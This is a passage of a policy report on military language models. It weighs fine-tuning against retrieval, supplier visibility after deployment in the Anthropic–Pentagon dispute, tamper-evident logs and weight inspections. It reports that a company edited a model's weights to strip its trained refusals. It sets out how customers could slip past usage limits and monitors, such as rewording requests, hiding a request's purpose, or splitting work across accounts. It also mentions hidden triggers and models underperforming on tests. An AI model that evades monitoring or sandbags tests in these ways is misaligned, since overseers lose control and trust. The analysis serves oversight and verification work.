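|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | None |
| Moderate | 69.5% | −2.0% |
| Stronger | 88.2% | −7.1% |
| Very strong | 93.1% | −14.3% |
| Strongest reported | 82.7% | −34.2% |

The averages don't show how widely results varied by subject. A version that answered about 80% of the questions scored as well as the original model on one set of combat medicine questions, but 16% lower on questions about the C-130 transport aircraft. FitzGerald and colleagues compared correct answers from the original with wrong ones from heavily edited versions and found no clear pattern in the errors. This is a serious drawback because users would not know which answers to check.

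The company concludes that armies need models trained without refusals from the start, which is also the kind of product it hopes to sell. Its own results suggest that an army could avoid many refusals more cheaply by choosing a different existing model. The moderately edited model answered only about three percentage points more of the questions than unmodified DeepSeek R1. The US military is unlikely to rely on a Chinese model, but Meta's Llama 4 Scout answered 54.3% and Google's Gemma 3 27B answered 48.4%.

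Settings can also change how often a model answers. Turning reasoning on or off changed Grok 4.1 Fast's answer rate by more than 41 percentage points, without any change in weights if both versions run on the same ones, as their shared name suggests. Claude 4.5 Sonnet returned blanks for 12.8% of the questions, probably because of filters outside the model. According to the paper, these would likely be fairly easy to remove for a military customer. The main results come from tests without a prompt explaining who is asking and why. Adding one would be the obvious thing to try before editing any weights.

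### Military knowledge

Fine-tuning open models for military use was already under way in 2024. A June paper by Chinese researchers, some of them from the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, described ChatBIT, a version of one of Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama models fine-tuned on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. In November, Scale AI announced Defense Llama, a version of Llama 3 fine-tuned on material including military doctrine and the laws of war. Both projects show that organisations that could not build a leading model themselves could still fine-tune an open one, but neither established whether this worked better than giving the original model the same documents in its prompt.

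*EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) reports more data. The company made 1.6 million training records by having one language model summarise each military document, a second write questions and answers about passages from it, and a third reject or repair the bad ones. It then fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b on these records and compared the resulting model with GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, on four tests. The table gives the results with both models at their medium reasoning setting.

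| Test | Questions | Who wrote them | EdgeRunner's errors compared with GPT-5's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms, mainly infantry | 180 | AI, checked by officers | 27% fewer, not significant |
| Combat medicine | 446 | AI, checked by officers | 32% more, not significant |
| Cyber operations | 142 | A former Army cyber expert | 39% more, not significant |
| General military knowledge | 5,000 | AI, checked by officers | 5% fewer, significant |

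EdgeRunner 20B won three comparisons, lost two and tied seven across three reasoning settings and four tests, which is a good result for a model small enough to run on a laptop. But a tie means only that the test could not detect a difference, and with 142 questions, even 39% more errors counted as a tie.

The tests also favoured EdgeRunner because the company generated three of them with the same kind of software that produced its training data, so its model had trained on similar questions. The company removed the overlapping questions it found, but that does not remove a shared style. A language model marked the answers, and the tests remain private, although US military staff can ask to audit them. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer models have replaced it.

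The main results include no military scores for gpt-oss-20b before fine-tuning, so they do not show how much the new weights contributed. They also include no run in which either model could search the manuals. The correct answers came from official doctrine, the sort of material retrieval handles well. EdgeRunner's own product includes retrieval, so a user can select a document, ask about it and get an answer with links to the relevant passages.

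A better test would run the original and fine-tuned models on the same questions, each with and without retrieval. Suppose the original model answers 60% correctly without the manuals and 85% with them, while the fine-tuned model answers 75% and 88%. Fine-tuning would add 15 points for a user without the manuals but only 3 for a user who has them. No published military study makes this comparison, although it would cost little for a company that already has both models and the retrieval software.

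Without those numbers, the case for retrieval rests on how easily people can check and correct records, as with the bridge ratings. Updating a fine-tuned model takes further training, which can go wrong. In one pair of EdgeRunner's trials, the model trained with weight adjustments ten times as large made about four and a half times as many errors on the combat arms questions.

Fine-tuning can help when a search is likely to fail. A soldier who doesn't know the official name for a piece of equipment may search for the wrong words, but a model trained on the jargon could still identify the equipment. A glossary in the prompt would solve the same problem for a few hundred terms, but long glossaries slow the model down and make it more likely to overlook other material in the prompt.

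### Sensor data and disconnected equipment

Retrieval works less well for radar echoes and sonar recordings. A commercial model has probably seen few of them in training, and a written description of a submarine's sound does not teach it to recognise that sound in a recording. Anduril and OpenAI planned to train models on counter-drone data to address this kind of problem, but they have published no results. Anthropic's claim that Claude Gov interprets cybersecurity data better has not been publicly tested either.

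An army can instead train a small specialised model to read the signal and pass its conclusion as text to a commercial language model whose weights are unchanged. Maven's image models already do roughly this. The drawback is that the language model receives only a label. If the image model outputs "truck, 70% confidence", the language model can't use the picture to identify a launch rail on the truck. Nobody has published a military comparison of this arrangement with a single model fine-tuned on raw sensor data.

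A model used on equipment without a network connection has to fit on that equipment, and commercial terms may also limit the choice of model. TechInformed reports that OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon covers only cloud use, which would exclude a laptop on a submarine. A military that wants an OpenAI model on such a laptop would have to use one of the company's open-weight models.

FitzGerald and colleagues measured how fast gpt-oss-20b runs on ordinary hardware. Answers in their military tests averaged 2,625 tokens, including the model's reasoning. At the speeds they report, an answer of that length takes about 10 seconds on a computer with a high-end graphics card and nearly two minutes on a MacBook Air. GPT-5 through OpenAI's service would take about 17 seconds, if the network connection works.

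These timings are for the unmodified model, and fine-tuning does not make it faster. Retrieval also works without a network, because the laptop can store the manuals and the search index. Reading 2,000 tokens of retrieved text would add five or six seconds on the MacBook Air. The argument for fine-tuning is that a small model knows less and reasons less well than a large one, and training on the user's subject could make up part of the difference. EdgeRunner's results are consistent with that, but they don't show that a small unmodified model with the right manuals would do worse than a fine-tuned one.

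EdgeRunner's customers want more than custom weights. According to Defense One, its WarClaw agent searches databases, drafts briefings, works with Word, Excel and Outlook, and can run without an internet connection. The company is working with the Navy to put its software on submarines and warships. These contracts are evidence of demand for software that the user controls, but they do not show how much of that demand is for fine-tuning.

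### Training on classified data

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing whether to let companies such as OpenAI and xAI train models on classified data. This would produce separate versions for military use, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*. According to The Decoder, training would take place in an accredited data centre that holds a copy of the model and the classified data. The department would still own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. Before using classified data, the department planned to test the method on unclassified data such as commercial satellite images.

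Training could teach a model patterns that retrieval cannot supply, because they are spread across more documents than fit in the model's input. An experienced analyst, for example, learns from thousands of surveillance reports what normal activity at an airfield looks like, and notices when something is missing. A model trained on those reports might learn this too, although no public test shows that this works with intelligence data.

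The main security problem with training a model on secrets is that its weights can't restrict each secret to the people cleared to see it. With retrieval, the scaffold can check what an analyst is allowed to see before it passes any text to the model. Brian Raymond, who runs the data company Unstructured, makes this argument in The News International's *Can AI protect classified data?*, and his company has a commercial interest in it. Once a model has learned a secret in training, anyone who can ask it questions might get the secret out, perhaps by accident. Training the model to refuse to reveal secrets helps, but learned refusals of this kind can be removed, as EdgeRunner did by editing its own model.

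Separate models for separate groups would be safer but would quickly become impractical. If an agency keeps secrets in 10 compartments and people can have access to any combination of them, there are 1,023 (2¹⁰ − 1) combinations. Most would have no members, but even 30 combinations in use would require 30 models to train, store and protect. A stolen copy of the weights could also contain traces of everything the model had learned.

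Retrieval still carries some risk, because a scaffold with badly set permissions can expose an entire database. Emily Harding of CSIS, quoted in the same article, says too much data creates security risks while too little makes the tools less useful. But an administrator who finds a wrong permission can correct it in minutes. Removing one report from a trained model is much harder, and the cautious solution is to retrain it without the report.

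No public report since March shows that the Pentagon has begun this training. Vincent's September article refers to "military-tuned" models but does not explain the tuning. TechRadar's *Pentagon rolls out ChatGPT and Grok built for 'warfighter needs'* presents the versions of ChatGPT and Grok that joined GenAI.mil in August as tailored to military users, and MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil* calls them "military-specific". The Grok features that MeriTalk lists include a choice of reasoning modes, customisable workspaces and reusable "playbooks", all of which a company could add without changing any weights.

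The Pentagon wants to be able to change suppliers easily, which is another reason to hesitate over classified training. Emil Michael told Vincent and other reporters that the leading company changes every month or even every week. The department would have to repeat the training for each new base model or keep using an older one.

### Which tasks need new weights?

| Task | What can be done without changing the language model | Evidence for changing it |
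|---|---|---|
| Questions about doctrine and equipment | Retrieval from current manuals | Small fine-tuned model often tied with GPT-5, but without a comparison with retrieval |
| Summaries of intelligence reports | Prompts and retrieved reports | No published comparison |
| Questions that models refuse | Another model, different settings, looser filters | Large effect from editing weights, with some loss of accuracy |
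| Rare languages and dialects | Translation software, glossaries | Anthropic's description of Claude Gov, without scores |
| Raw sensor data | A separate specialised model that passes on labels | Plans, but no published results |
| Patterns across many secret reports | Statistical software, limited retrieval | A plan to train, with no public sign that it has begun |
| Work without a network | A small open model with a local index | Same EdgeRunner tests, same missing comparison |

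Reducing refusals is the only task in the table where public measurements show that editing the weights made a large difference, and some unmodified models did almost as well. Retrieval is the sensible first choice for doctrine, equipment and intelligence summaries, because the facts change often and users can check the source. The theoretical case for new weights is strongest for languages and sensor data, where the model has to recognise something rather than look it up, but these tasks also have the least public evidence.

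An army can combine several methods in one system. For example, it could edit an open language model once to make it refuse fewer questions, train a separate model to read radar, and keep its manuals and bridge ratings in a database. The language model's weights would have changed, but most of the system's military knowledge would be stored outside that model.

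## What model providers can see after deployment

Anthropic reconstructed much of the 2025 espionage campaign from its own records because the hackers used its public service. The Pentagon ran Claude on classified networks, where Anthropic had no records to check, and according to Emil Michael, the company had to ask Palantir whether the military had used Claude in the Maduro raid.

Provider telemetry means the usage records a model's supplier can see, such as prompts, replies, accounts and volumes. Governments that agree to limit military AI might want it as evidence, because it can show how people used a model.

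### Who holds the records

A public service runs on servers the supplier controls. In the bridge example, the supplier would receive the officer's question, the bridge records the scaffold retrieved, the model's call to the route planner and the route the planner returned. It would not see the rest of the engineering database or learn whether a vehicle crossed the bridge. It would know who pays for the account, and it could replace the model or close the account at any time.

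A dedicated government cloud often puts another company between the model supplier and the users. Before Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, its *Responsible AI that meets government needs* listed Claude as available on Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms for unclassified and classified government work. The contract determines what the supplier can see in such a cloud.

In an air-gapped installation, the records stay on a network with no connection to the public internet. Clouds for SECRET work are also air-gapped, so what the supplier can see depends more on whether it has staff or software inside the network than on which of these two arrangements is used. A user who downloads open weights needs nothing further from the supplier.

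| | Public service | Government cloud | Air-gapped installation | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has prompts, replies and tool calls | Supplier and customer | Customer and cloud company, supplier if the contract allows | Customer and its contractors | User |
| Who has account data | Supplier | Customer, perhaps the cloud company | Customer | User |
| Who keeps logs | Supplier, perhaps the customer | Customer, supplier if the contract allows | Customer | User, if anyone |
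| Who can update the model | Supplier | Supplier, usually with the customer's approval | Customer, by installing a new version | User |
| Who can stop it | Supplier or customer | Customer, supplier if it runs part of the software | Customer | User |

Customers can suspend a model quickly. On 27 February 2026, the day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, the General Services Administration said it was suspending Anthropic's models on its USAi service immediately. Judge Rita Lin describes the suspension in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which is also the most detailed public account of what Anthropic could see and control.

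### The missing kill switch

Michael set out the Pentagon's case against Anthropic in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He wrote that the company could "disable its technology" or change the model's behaviour during a military operation if it thought the military had crossed one of its red lines. He also warned of hidden backdoors and of "drift", in which Claude would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

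In April Anthropic told the federal appeals court in Washington that after deployment it had no visibility, no technical means of control and no "kill switch", Axios' *Anthropic* reports. In the California case, two Anthropic executives stated that the company hands its model to the department or a main contractor and afterwards cannot view prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Because the weights stay fixed during use, Anthropic can update Claude only by training a new model, which the department and the cloud companies test before the department approves it.

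This evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in winning the case. But the government had a strong reason to rebut it and did not, and Lin treated its silence as a concession that the fear of interference during an operation was unfounded. On 27 August she ruled that the designation was unlawful. Her findings are good evidence about Claude on the Pentagon's networks, but they do not establish what other suppliers can see.

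According to the order, the department had used Claude Gov, the national security version of Claude, through partner platforms since March 2025, so it is the most likely version in Maven.

Claude Gov has a monitoring program that records a risk score for each prompt on the classified network. The program cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot read the scores.

Michael also objected that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in operations. He later said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought to restrict operational decisions beyond its usage policy. Even if Michael's account is right, the arrangement depended on the department choosing to call, and Anthropic could not have seen a use that the department didn't mention.

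### Refusals that come from training

A supplier might be able to see how people use its model, change the model while it runs, or shape its behaviour in advance through training. On the classified networks, Anthropic could only shape Claude's behaviour through training, including that of any later version the department chose to install. The appeals court in Washington decided that this ability was enough.

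On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld a separate supply chain risk designation of Anthropic by two votes to one. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The majority relied instead on Anthropic's training of the model and the company's theoretical ability to supply updates. It read "manipulate" in the statute as "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas called manipulation a "certainty" rather than a risk because Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse some tasks. He did not doubt the company's good intentions.

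The two rulings apply different laws. The statute in the California case concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage a system, while the one in the Washington case covers "any person". The Washington judges said they had "no quarrel" with the California decision, according to the Associated Press report *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, carried by myMotherLode. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority had stretched the word "manipulate" beyond what Congress intended.

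PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) describes a court record in which Claude declined government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that Anthropic later resolved these problems. Lin discusses a 2025 case in which Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the commercial Claude instead of Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix that.

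A trained refusal can stop a lawful task as effectively as a switch, which supports the majority's view. But the supplier trains the refusal before delivery, so the customer can test for it. Common refusals are easy to find, and rarer ones take more prompts. If a model refuses one in 1,000 requests of a particular kind, 500 test prompts of that kind have a 39% chance of producing a refusal, and 3,000 have a 95% chance. A deliberately hidden trigger would be much harder to find, because testers would have to guess it. The department audited its Anthropic software for malicious changes and never claimed in the California case to have found any.

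The reasoning also applies well beyond Anthropic, since every supplier of language models trains them to behave in some ways and not others. Lawyers writing for Mondaq conclude that ordinary training, safety guardrails and contractual limits can all count as manipulation if they risk denying the government a function. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes the government's case that a supplier of mission-critical AI creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

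On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks one is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. No report of a decision had appeared by 3 December.

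### OpenAI's terms for classified work

On paper, OpenAI has more technical control over its classified deployment than Anthropic had. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a cloud-only deployment with cleared OpenAI staff "in the loop" and safety software that OpenAI runs itself, with "full discretion" over it. The company argues that this arrangement makes its red lines more enforceable than those in Anthropic's original contract. Safety software of this kind can block a request while the system is running, which is close to the power that Michael wrongly attributed to Anthropic.

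It is unclear whether the cleared staff see every prompt, a sample, or only what the classifiers flag. Before the deal, a source told Axios that OpenAI wanted researchers with security clearances who could track how its technology was used. But cleared staff can't share classified information with colleagues who lack clearance, so the company's management and safety teams could still know very little about particular operations.

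OpenAI's red lines rule out mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores, and directing autonomous weapons. The company said at first that it had built these limits into the architecture as well as the contract, according to AI Spectrum India's *OpenAI signs guardrailed AI deployment agreement with U.S. Department of War*. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Government national security partnerships* called them "contractual restrictions" and applied new principles to the company's existing Pentagon work.

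The later wording is more accurate. Keeping the model in the cloud prevents anyone from installing it on a drone, but a model in a data centre can still send tasks to drones over a radio link, as in the search of the road between the bridges. Keeping it in the cloud does even less to prevent surveillance, which mostly happens in data centres. A classifier might receive a request to sort 10,000 messages by topic that doesn't indicate whether Americans wrote them.

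| Limit | Type | How a customer could get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance | Contractual | Break the contract, unseen by Anthropic |
| Refusals trained into Claude | Technical, set before delivery | Reword the request or use another model |
| OpenAI's classifiers | Technical, adjustable during use | Hide the purpose of the request |
| OpenAI's cloud-only rule | Technical and contractual | Connect the cloud model to a weapon remotely |
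| A usage policy for an open model | Contractual | Ignore it |

Contractual limits provide some restraint because officials generally avoid breaking contracts and a whistleblower can point to a written term, but the limits can change. OpenAI describes its July principles as an "evolution" in response to changing capabilities, safeguards and threats. People also disagree about what such terms permit. According to Freedom Bunker, Michael told CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms prohibited battlefield management and weapons development. RedState reports that Anthropic allowed weapons development, and Lin found that by early 2026 Anthropic had agreed to drop most of its restrictions and was insisting on only two.

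The Pentagon called Anthropic's imagined access intolerable, yet it accepted safety software that OpenAI runs. The most likely explanation is that the department cared more about who sets the rules than about who has technical access, because OpenAI's contract allows "all lawful purposes," wording that Anthropic refused.

### Open weights, without a supplier watching

Meta received no prompts when Chinese researchers made ChatBIT, a military version of Llama. Outsiders know about the project because the researchers published a paper, but it does not show that any Chinese military unit uses the model.

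OpenAI is in the same position with its open models. EdgeRunner removed most refusals from one of them, which shows that a supplier of downloaded weights loses even the control over the model's behavior that it had through training. To enforce its policies in the drone swarm contest, OpenAI would have to rely on what its partners told it.

Without supplier records, the public evidence consists mainly of papers, procurement notices and company demonstrations. Developers choose what to publish, so the known cases probably overrepresent developers who wanted attention or funding. An army that quietly connected an open model to its own databases might leave no public trace.

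### Suppliers' records as evidence for an agreement

Suppose an agreement bans using language models to select targets and requires suppliers to report any such use they see. The reporting requirement could produce strong evidence on a public service. Anthropic's reports on espionage show that a supplier can link months of activity to one group and describe what the group did.

Military accounts are harder to find when their activity looks civilian. A haulage firm moving a 60-tonne crane asks much the same questions about bridges as an army moving a tank. Suppose a provider has a million business accounts, of which 100 secretly belong to military units. A monitoring program that catches 80 of these and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest would produce about 5,080 alerts, and only 1.6% of them would point to military accounts. Investigators would have to read the private conversations of thousands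 of innocent customers, and many of those conversations contain trade secrets or personal data.

A unit that expects monitoring can also split its work across accounts and suppliers. If a supplier investigates accounts that make more than 500 suspicious requests a month, a unit with 6,000 requests could spread them over 20 accounts and stay at 300 each. It could also ask one supplier's model about roads and another's about enemy radar, so that neither supplier sees the whole plan. Suppliers could detect more by pooling their records, but they are competitors, and a shared database of customers' prompts would be an attractive target for spies.

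Secrecy makes usage data from classified networks hard to share, because even a daily count of requests could reveal that a headquarters had become busier shortly before an attack. Governments would want something of equal value in return for such data. Caroline Zier, who leads OpenAI's national security strategy work, advised American negotiators to think about what they can expect from China in exchange for what they share, as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

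Suppliers would also have good reasons not to report their own military to foreign inspectors. Michael's memo listed Anthropic's private question to a contractor about a military operation among the reasons for treating the company as a risk. Anthropic told the court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. If a private question can help put that much business at risk, few companies will volunteer information to foreign inspectors.

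A supplier is also subject to pressure from its own government. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without its restrictions. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the phase-out. Anthropic could sue, and won one of its two cases, but a Chinese supplier would probably find it much harder to defy Beijing. Another government would therefore have little reason to trust either company's assurance that its country's military had complied.

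These weaknesses mostly affect a supplier's report that it saw no banned use, which is almost worthless as evidence when the army could have used a classified network, a competitor's service or a downloaded model. A supplier's detailed record of a banned use is still valuable, especially if the victims' own records support it.

### Logs that the customer keeps

The customer could keep the records itself, in a form that makes later changes detectable. A program placed between the scaffold and the model would record each prompt, reply and tool call with the time. It would then calculate a hash, a short code that works like a fingerprint, from the new record and the previous hash:

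hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, rₙ)

Here rₙ is the new record, H is the hash function and hₙ is the new fingerprint. Changing any record changes its fingerprint and every later one. Each evening, the army would give inspectors the latest fingerprint. They could not work out the records' contents from it, as long as each record includes a long random number to prevent guessing.

Suppose the log in the bridge example shows that the model recommended Mill Bridge, which then collapsed under a vehicle. If the army later changed the record to Station Bridge, the last fingerprint would no longer match the inspectors' copy. Engineers can also arrange the fingerprints in a tree, which lets the army reveal one record and prove it is in the log without revealing the others.

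This would restore much of what a supplier sees on a public service, including the order of events, while the secrets stay with the army. Claude Gov's risk scores show that software on a classified network can already record something about every prompt. However, the scores contain much less information, and Lin's findings include nothing about protection against tampering.

Someone would still have to read the logs. Maven's users were processing the equivalent of up to 6 million pages a day on the top-secret network alone. Checking 1% of that would take 200 people reading 300 pages a day each. OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* similarly argues that government watchdogs with small teams and old methods cannot review systems that work at machine speed. Random samples help if violations are common. If 1% of the records show a banned use, a sample of 300 has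 a 95% chance of including at least one, but the chance falls to 3% if only one record in 10,000 does.

The fingerprints also prove only that nobody changed the records after the army handed over the evening's code, not that the records were true or complete when the program made them. Inspectors could compare the log with the servers' workload. If the servers ran for 20 hours and the log accounts for 8, the army would have to explain the difference. But this works only for servers the inspectors know about, and an army could run a second copy of the model elsewhere without the logging program.

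## What a weight inspection would find, and what agreements could cover instead

Logs kept by the customer would show inspectors how an army uses a model, so the army might refuse to share them. A weight inspection is less intrusive because it mainly reveals which model the army runs. Suppose an army claims that its bridge-planning system runs an unmodified commercial model with 70 billion weights. Inspectors could check this in five steps. The army declares the model, and the supplier records its fingerprint. The inspectors then compare the deployed copy with that fingerprint, test what the copy can do, and confirm that it produces the system's answers.

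### From declaration to testing

The declaration identifies the model, its version and the numerical format of its weights. It also has to list every other set of trained parameters that the server loads, such as a LoRA file, because inspectors who checked only the base file would miss the training stored elsewhere. A government could make such a declaration today, but inspectors would have no technical way to verify that it was complete.

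The supplier then calculates a fingerprint of the original model with a standard hash function such as SHA-256:

f = H(θ)

Here θ is the full set of weights in a fixed order and f is a 256-bit code. Changing one weight out of 70 billion gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second set of weights with the same code. The supplier can give inspectors the code without giving away the model. This step already works today. At two bytes per weight, the file is 140 gigabytes, so a server that hashes one gigabyte a second finishes in under two and a half minutes.

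Comparing the deployed copy takes the same calculation, but inspectors need a reason to trust the computer that does it, because the army's server could store the correct result and return it on request while running a different model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes doing the calculation inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a chip that the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip hashes the weights and the code that runs them, then signs the result with its own private key. Inspectors can check that the signed hashes from testing and deployment match.

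Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that this method needed another one to four years of development. Nvidia's version at the time worked with only one chip, and the model in this example would not have fitted in the 80 gigabytes of memory on an Nvidia H100. Nvidia also did not design the feature to withstand advanced physical attacks, which an army that owns the chips is well placed to attempt. The comparison therefore works today between parties that trust each other's hardware, but it is not yet reliable against a state trying to cheat. Giving inspectors physical access could partly make up for this weakness.

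Testing shows the minimum a model can do. A model that plans a crossing correctly has that ability, but one that fails may have it too, because the testers may have used a poor prompt or a weak scaffold, or the developer may have trained the model to do badly on tests. Scher and Thiergart think it may be impossible to rule out deliberate underperformance in sufficiently advanced systems. They also note that good tests can require fine-tuning the model or examining its internal activity, which takes much more access than comparing two codes.

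### Checking which weights produced an answer

Even a correct fingerprint shows only that the declared weights are on the server. The army could keep them there for inspectors and send its real work to another model, so the last step is to check that the declared weights produced the system's actual answers.

The same model can give different replies to the same prompt, which complicates the obvious method of running a prompt again and comparing the replies. Computers round their results after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order of the additions depends on how busy the server is. A tiny difference can change one token, and every later token depends on it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different replies, even though the software always picked the most likely token.

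One solution is to remove the variation. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system whose honest re-runs match bit for bit if the model, chip type, prompt, settings and random seed are the same. A random seed is the number from which software generates its "random" choices. *LLM-42* (2026) describes software that generates text quickly, then checks it under fixed conditions and goes back if the results differ. Both accounts come from the people who built the systems. Karvonen and colleagues accept that exact repetition is possible on fixed hardware, but point out that real services mix several types of chip and software.

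Their own method tolerates small differences. For each possible next token i, the model calculates a score ℓᵢ. The software adds a random number gᵢ, scaled by a setting T called the temperature, and picks the token with the highest total:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

An inspector who knows the seed can generate the same random numbers. The inspector runs the declared model on the logged text and measures how far the logged token's total falls below the highest total:

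δ = max(z) − z_logged

Suppose the temperature is 1 and the declared model gives "Station" a score of 5.0 and "Mill" a score of 4.0. Adding the random numbers, 0.2 and 0.6, gives totals of 5.2 and 4.6, so the model should output "Station". If the log contains "Mill", the gap is 0.6. Rounding might explain a gap of 0.01, but rarely one this large. Inspectors average the gaps over many tokens because a single gap is weak evidence.

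In tests on three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, over 98% of tokens matched exactly when the operator ran the declared configuration. When the operator secretly used weights compressed to four bits each, the method detected the change almost perfectly from 300 tokens. Smaller deviations took thousands of tokens to detect. On the largest model, the standard version of the method missed the two smallest deviations when the comparison included different types of chip. The tests covered compression, wrong settings and simulated bugs, but not fine-tuned models. The method should also detect a fine-tuned model that answers noticeably differently, but it might miss one that differs only on rare prompts.

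Two requirements make the method awkward for military inspections. Inspectors need the weights, which closed-model suppliers treat as trade secrets, so the check would have to happen in a data centre that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". Inspectors also need the exact input, which in the bridge example includes the engineering records that the scaffold retrieved and the route planner's results. The last step of a weight inspection would therefore reveal some of the system's data and tools, but only if the army handed over its real prompts.

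An army that wanted to hide something would give inspectors harmless prompts. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), which studies companies that secretly substitute cheaper models, describes similar tricks, such as recognising test questions and sending only those to the advertised model. *API-TAIL* (2026) presents a way to detect partial substitution from the text alone, by finding individual replies that the claimed model would be unlikely to produce at any temperature. Inspectors using this method would not need the seed, but they would still have to score the replies with the claimed model and see a fair sample of replies from the army's actual use.

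Zero-knowledge proofs would in theory solve the secrecy problem, because they let an operator prove that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the weights. But they are impractical for checking a working headquarters. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs 803 seconds of proving per token for a model with 13 billion parameters, so proving a 2,000-token reply would take more than 18 days. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that such methods did not keep the model's design confidential.

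### What a fingerprint leaves out

The fingerprint f = H(θ) depends only on the weights, so connecting or removing the bridge records, the route planner, the user's permissions or the approval step does not change it. A bank's customer service chatbot and an army's targeting assistant have the same fingerprint if they run the same version of a model. A match is strong evidence that nobody retrained the model, but inspectors cannot use it to tell what the army connected to the model.

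Inspectors could also hash the scaffold's code, as Scher and Thiergart suggest for the code that runs the model. This would reveal a change in the software. But a scaffold often reads its list of tools and databases from a separate settings file, so an administrator could connect a weapons database without changing the hashed code.

A changed fingerprint shows that at least one weight is different, but not how many changed, by how much or why. Compressing a model to fit on a laptop changes nearly every stored number without teaching the model anything. The fingerprint also changes when a hospital fine-tunes the model on radiology reports, a company makes it more polite or an army trains it on targeting manuals, and the new fingerprint doesn't show which of these happened.

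Suppose inspectors check 1,000 deployed copies of commercial models, 50 of which are in military systems. Ten of the military copies are fine-tuned and 40 are unmodified. Of the 950 civilian copies, 600 have been compressed or fine-tuned. Inspectors who investigated every copy with changed weights would have 610 cases, 1.6% of them military, and would miss 40 of the 50 military systems. They could inspect only military sites, but then they would learn of the military purpose from the location, not the weights.

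Better records could make a change easier to interpret. Scher and Thiergart describe tamper-resistant audit trails that might show whether one model is a slightly altered version of another. If the trail included the training data, inspectors could see, for example, that an army had trained the model on 100,000 targeting records. Inspectors could also run both versions on the same tests and see where the new one had improved. A large improvement in matching weapons to targets would be a good clue to the purpose of the change. Finding no such improvement would be less informative, because EdgeRunner's results on military questions were often statistically tied with those of a general commercial model.

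### The case for controlling weights anyway

Someone who favours controlling weights can accept all of this. A scaffold is useless without a model that can interpret its records and write sensible tool calls. If governments limit how capable models become, they also limit every system anyone could build around them, without inspectors having to find each one.

The earlier six-step task shows why this argument is attractive. If a checker catches half of all failures and retries work as often as first attempts, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task 46% of the time. A weaker model that gets each step right 30% of the time completes it only 0.4% of the time. The checker multiplies the weaker model's success rate by about six, but the rate is still too low to be useful.

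*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed proposal of this kind. It comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of AI that could outthink and destroy humanity. The draft agreement would limit the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

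| Training run | Operations | Treatment in MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Up to 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| Medium | 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Large | Over 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Over 10²³ | Prohibited |

A training run of 10²² operations takes about a week on 16 H100 chips, and one of 10²⁴ takes about two years. Inspectors would therefore look for large groups of chips, which are expensive, come from few factories and use a lot of electricity. Scher and colleagues argue that it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new AI than that nobody is using an existing one for dangerous work. This difference is a strong reason to control training if the danger comes from models that do not exist yet.

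The argument is weaker for military systems that use today's models. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025, and they accept that nobody can stop people from using those with published weights. The best open models were only months behind the best closed ones in 2026, so a limit set below today's best models would still leave armies with many capable ones.

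The limit on further training would not prevent most military fine-tuning either. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. EdgeRunner trained a model with about 20 billion parameters on 1.6 million records. If the records averaged 1,000 tokens, one pass through them would take

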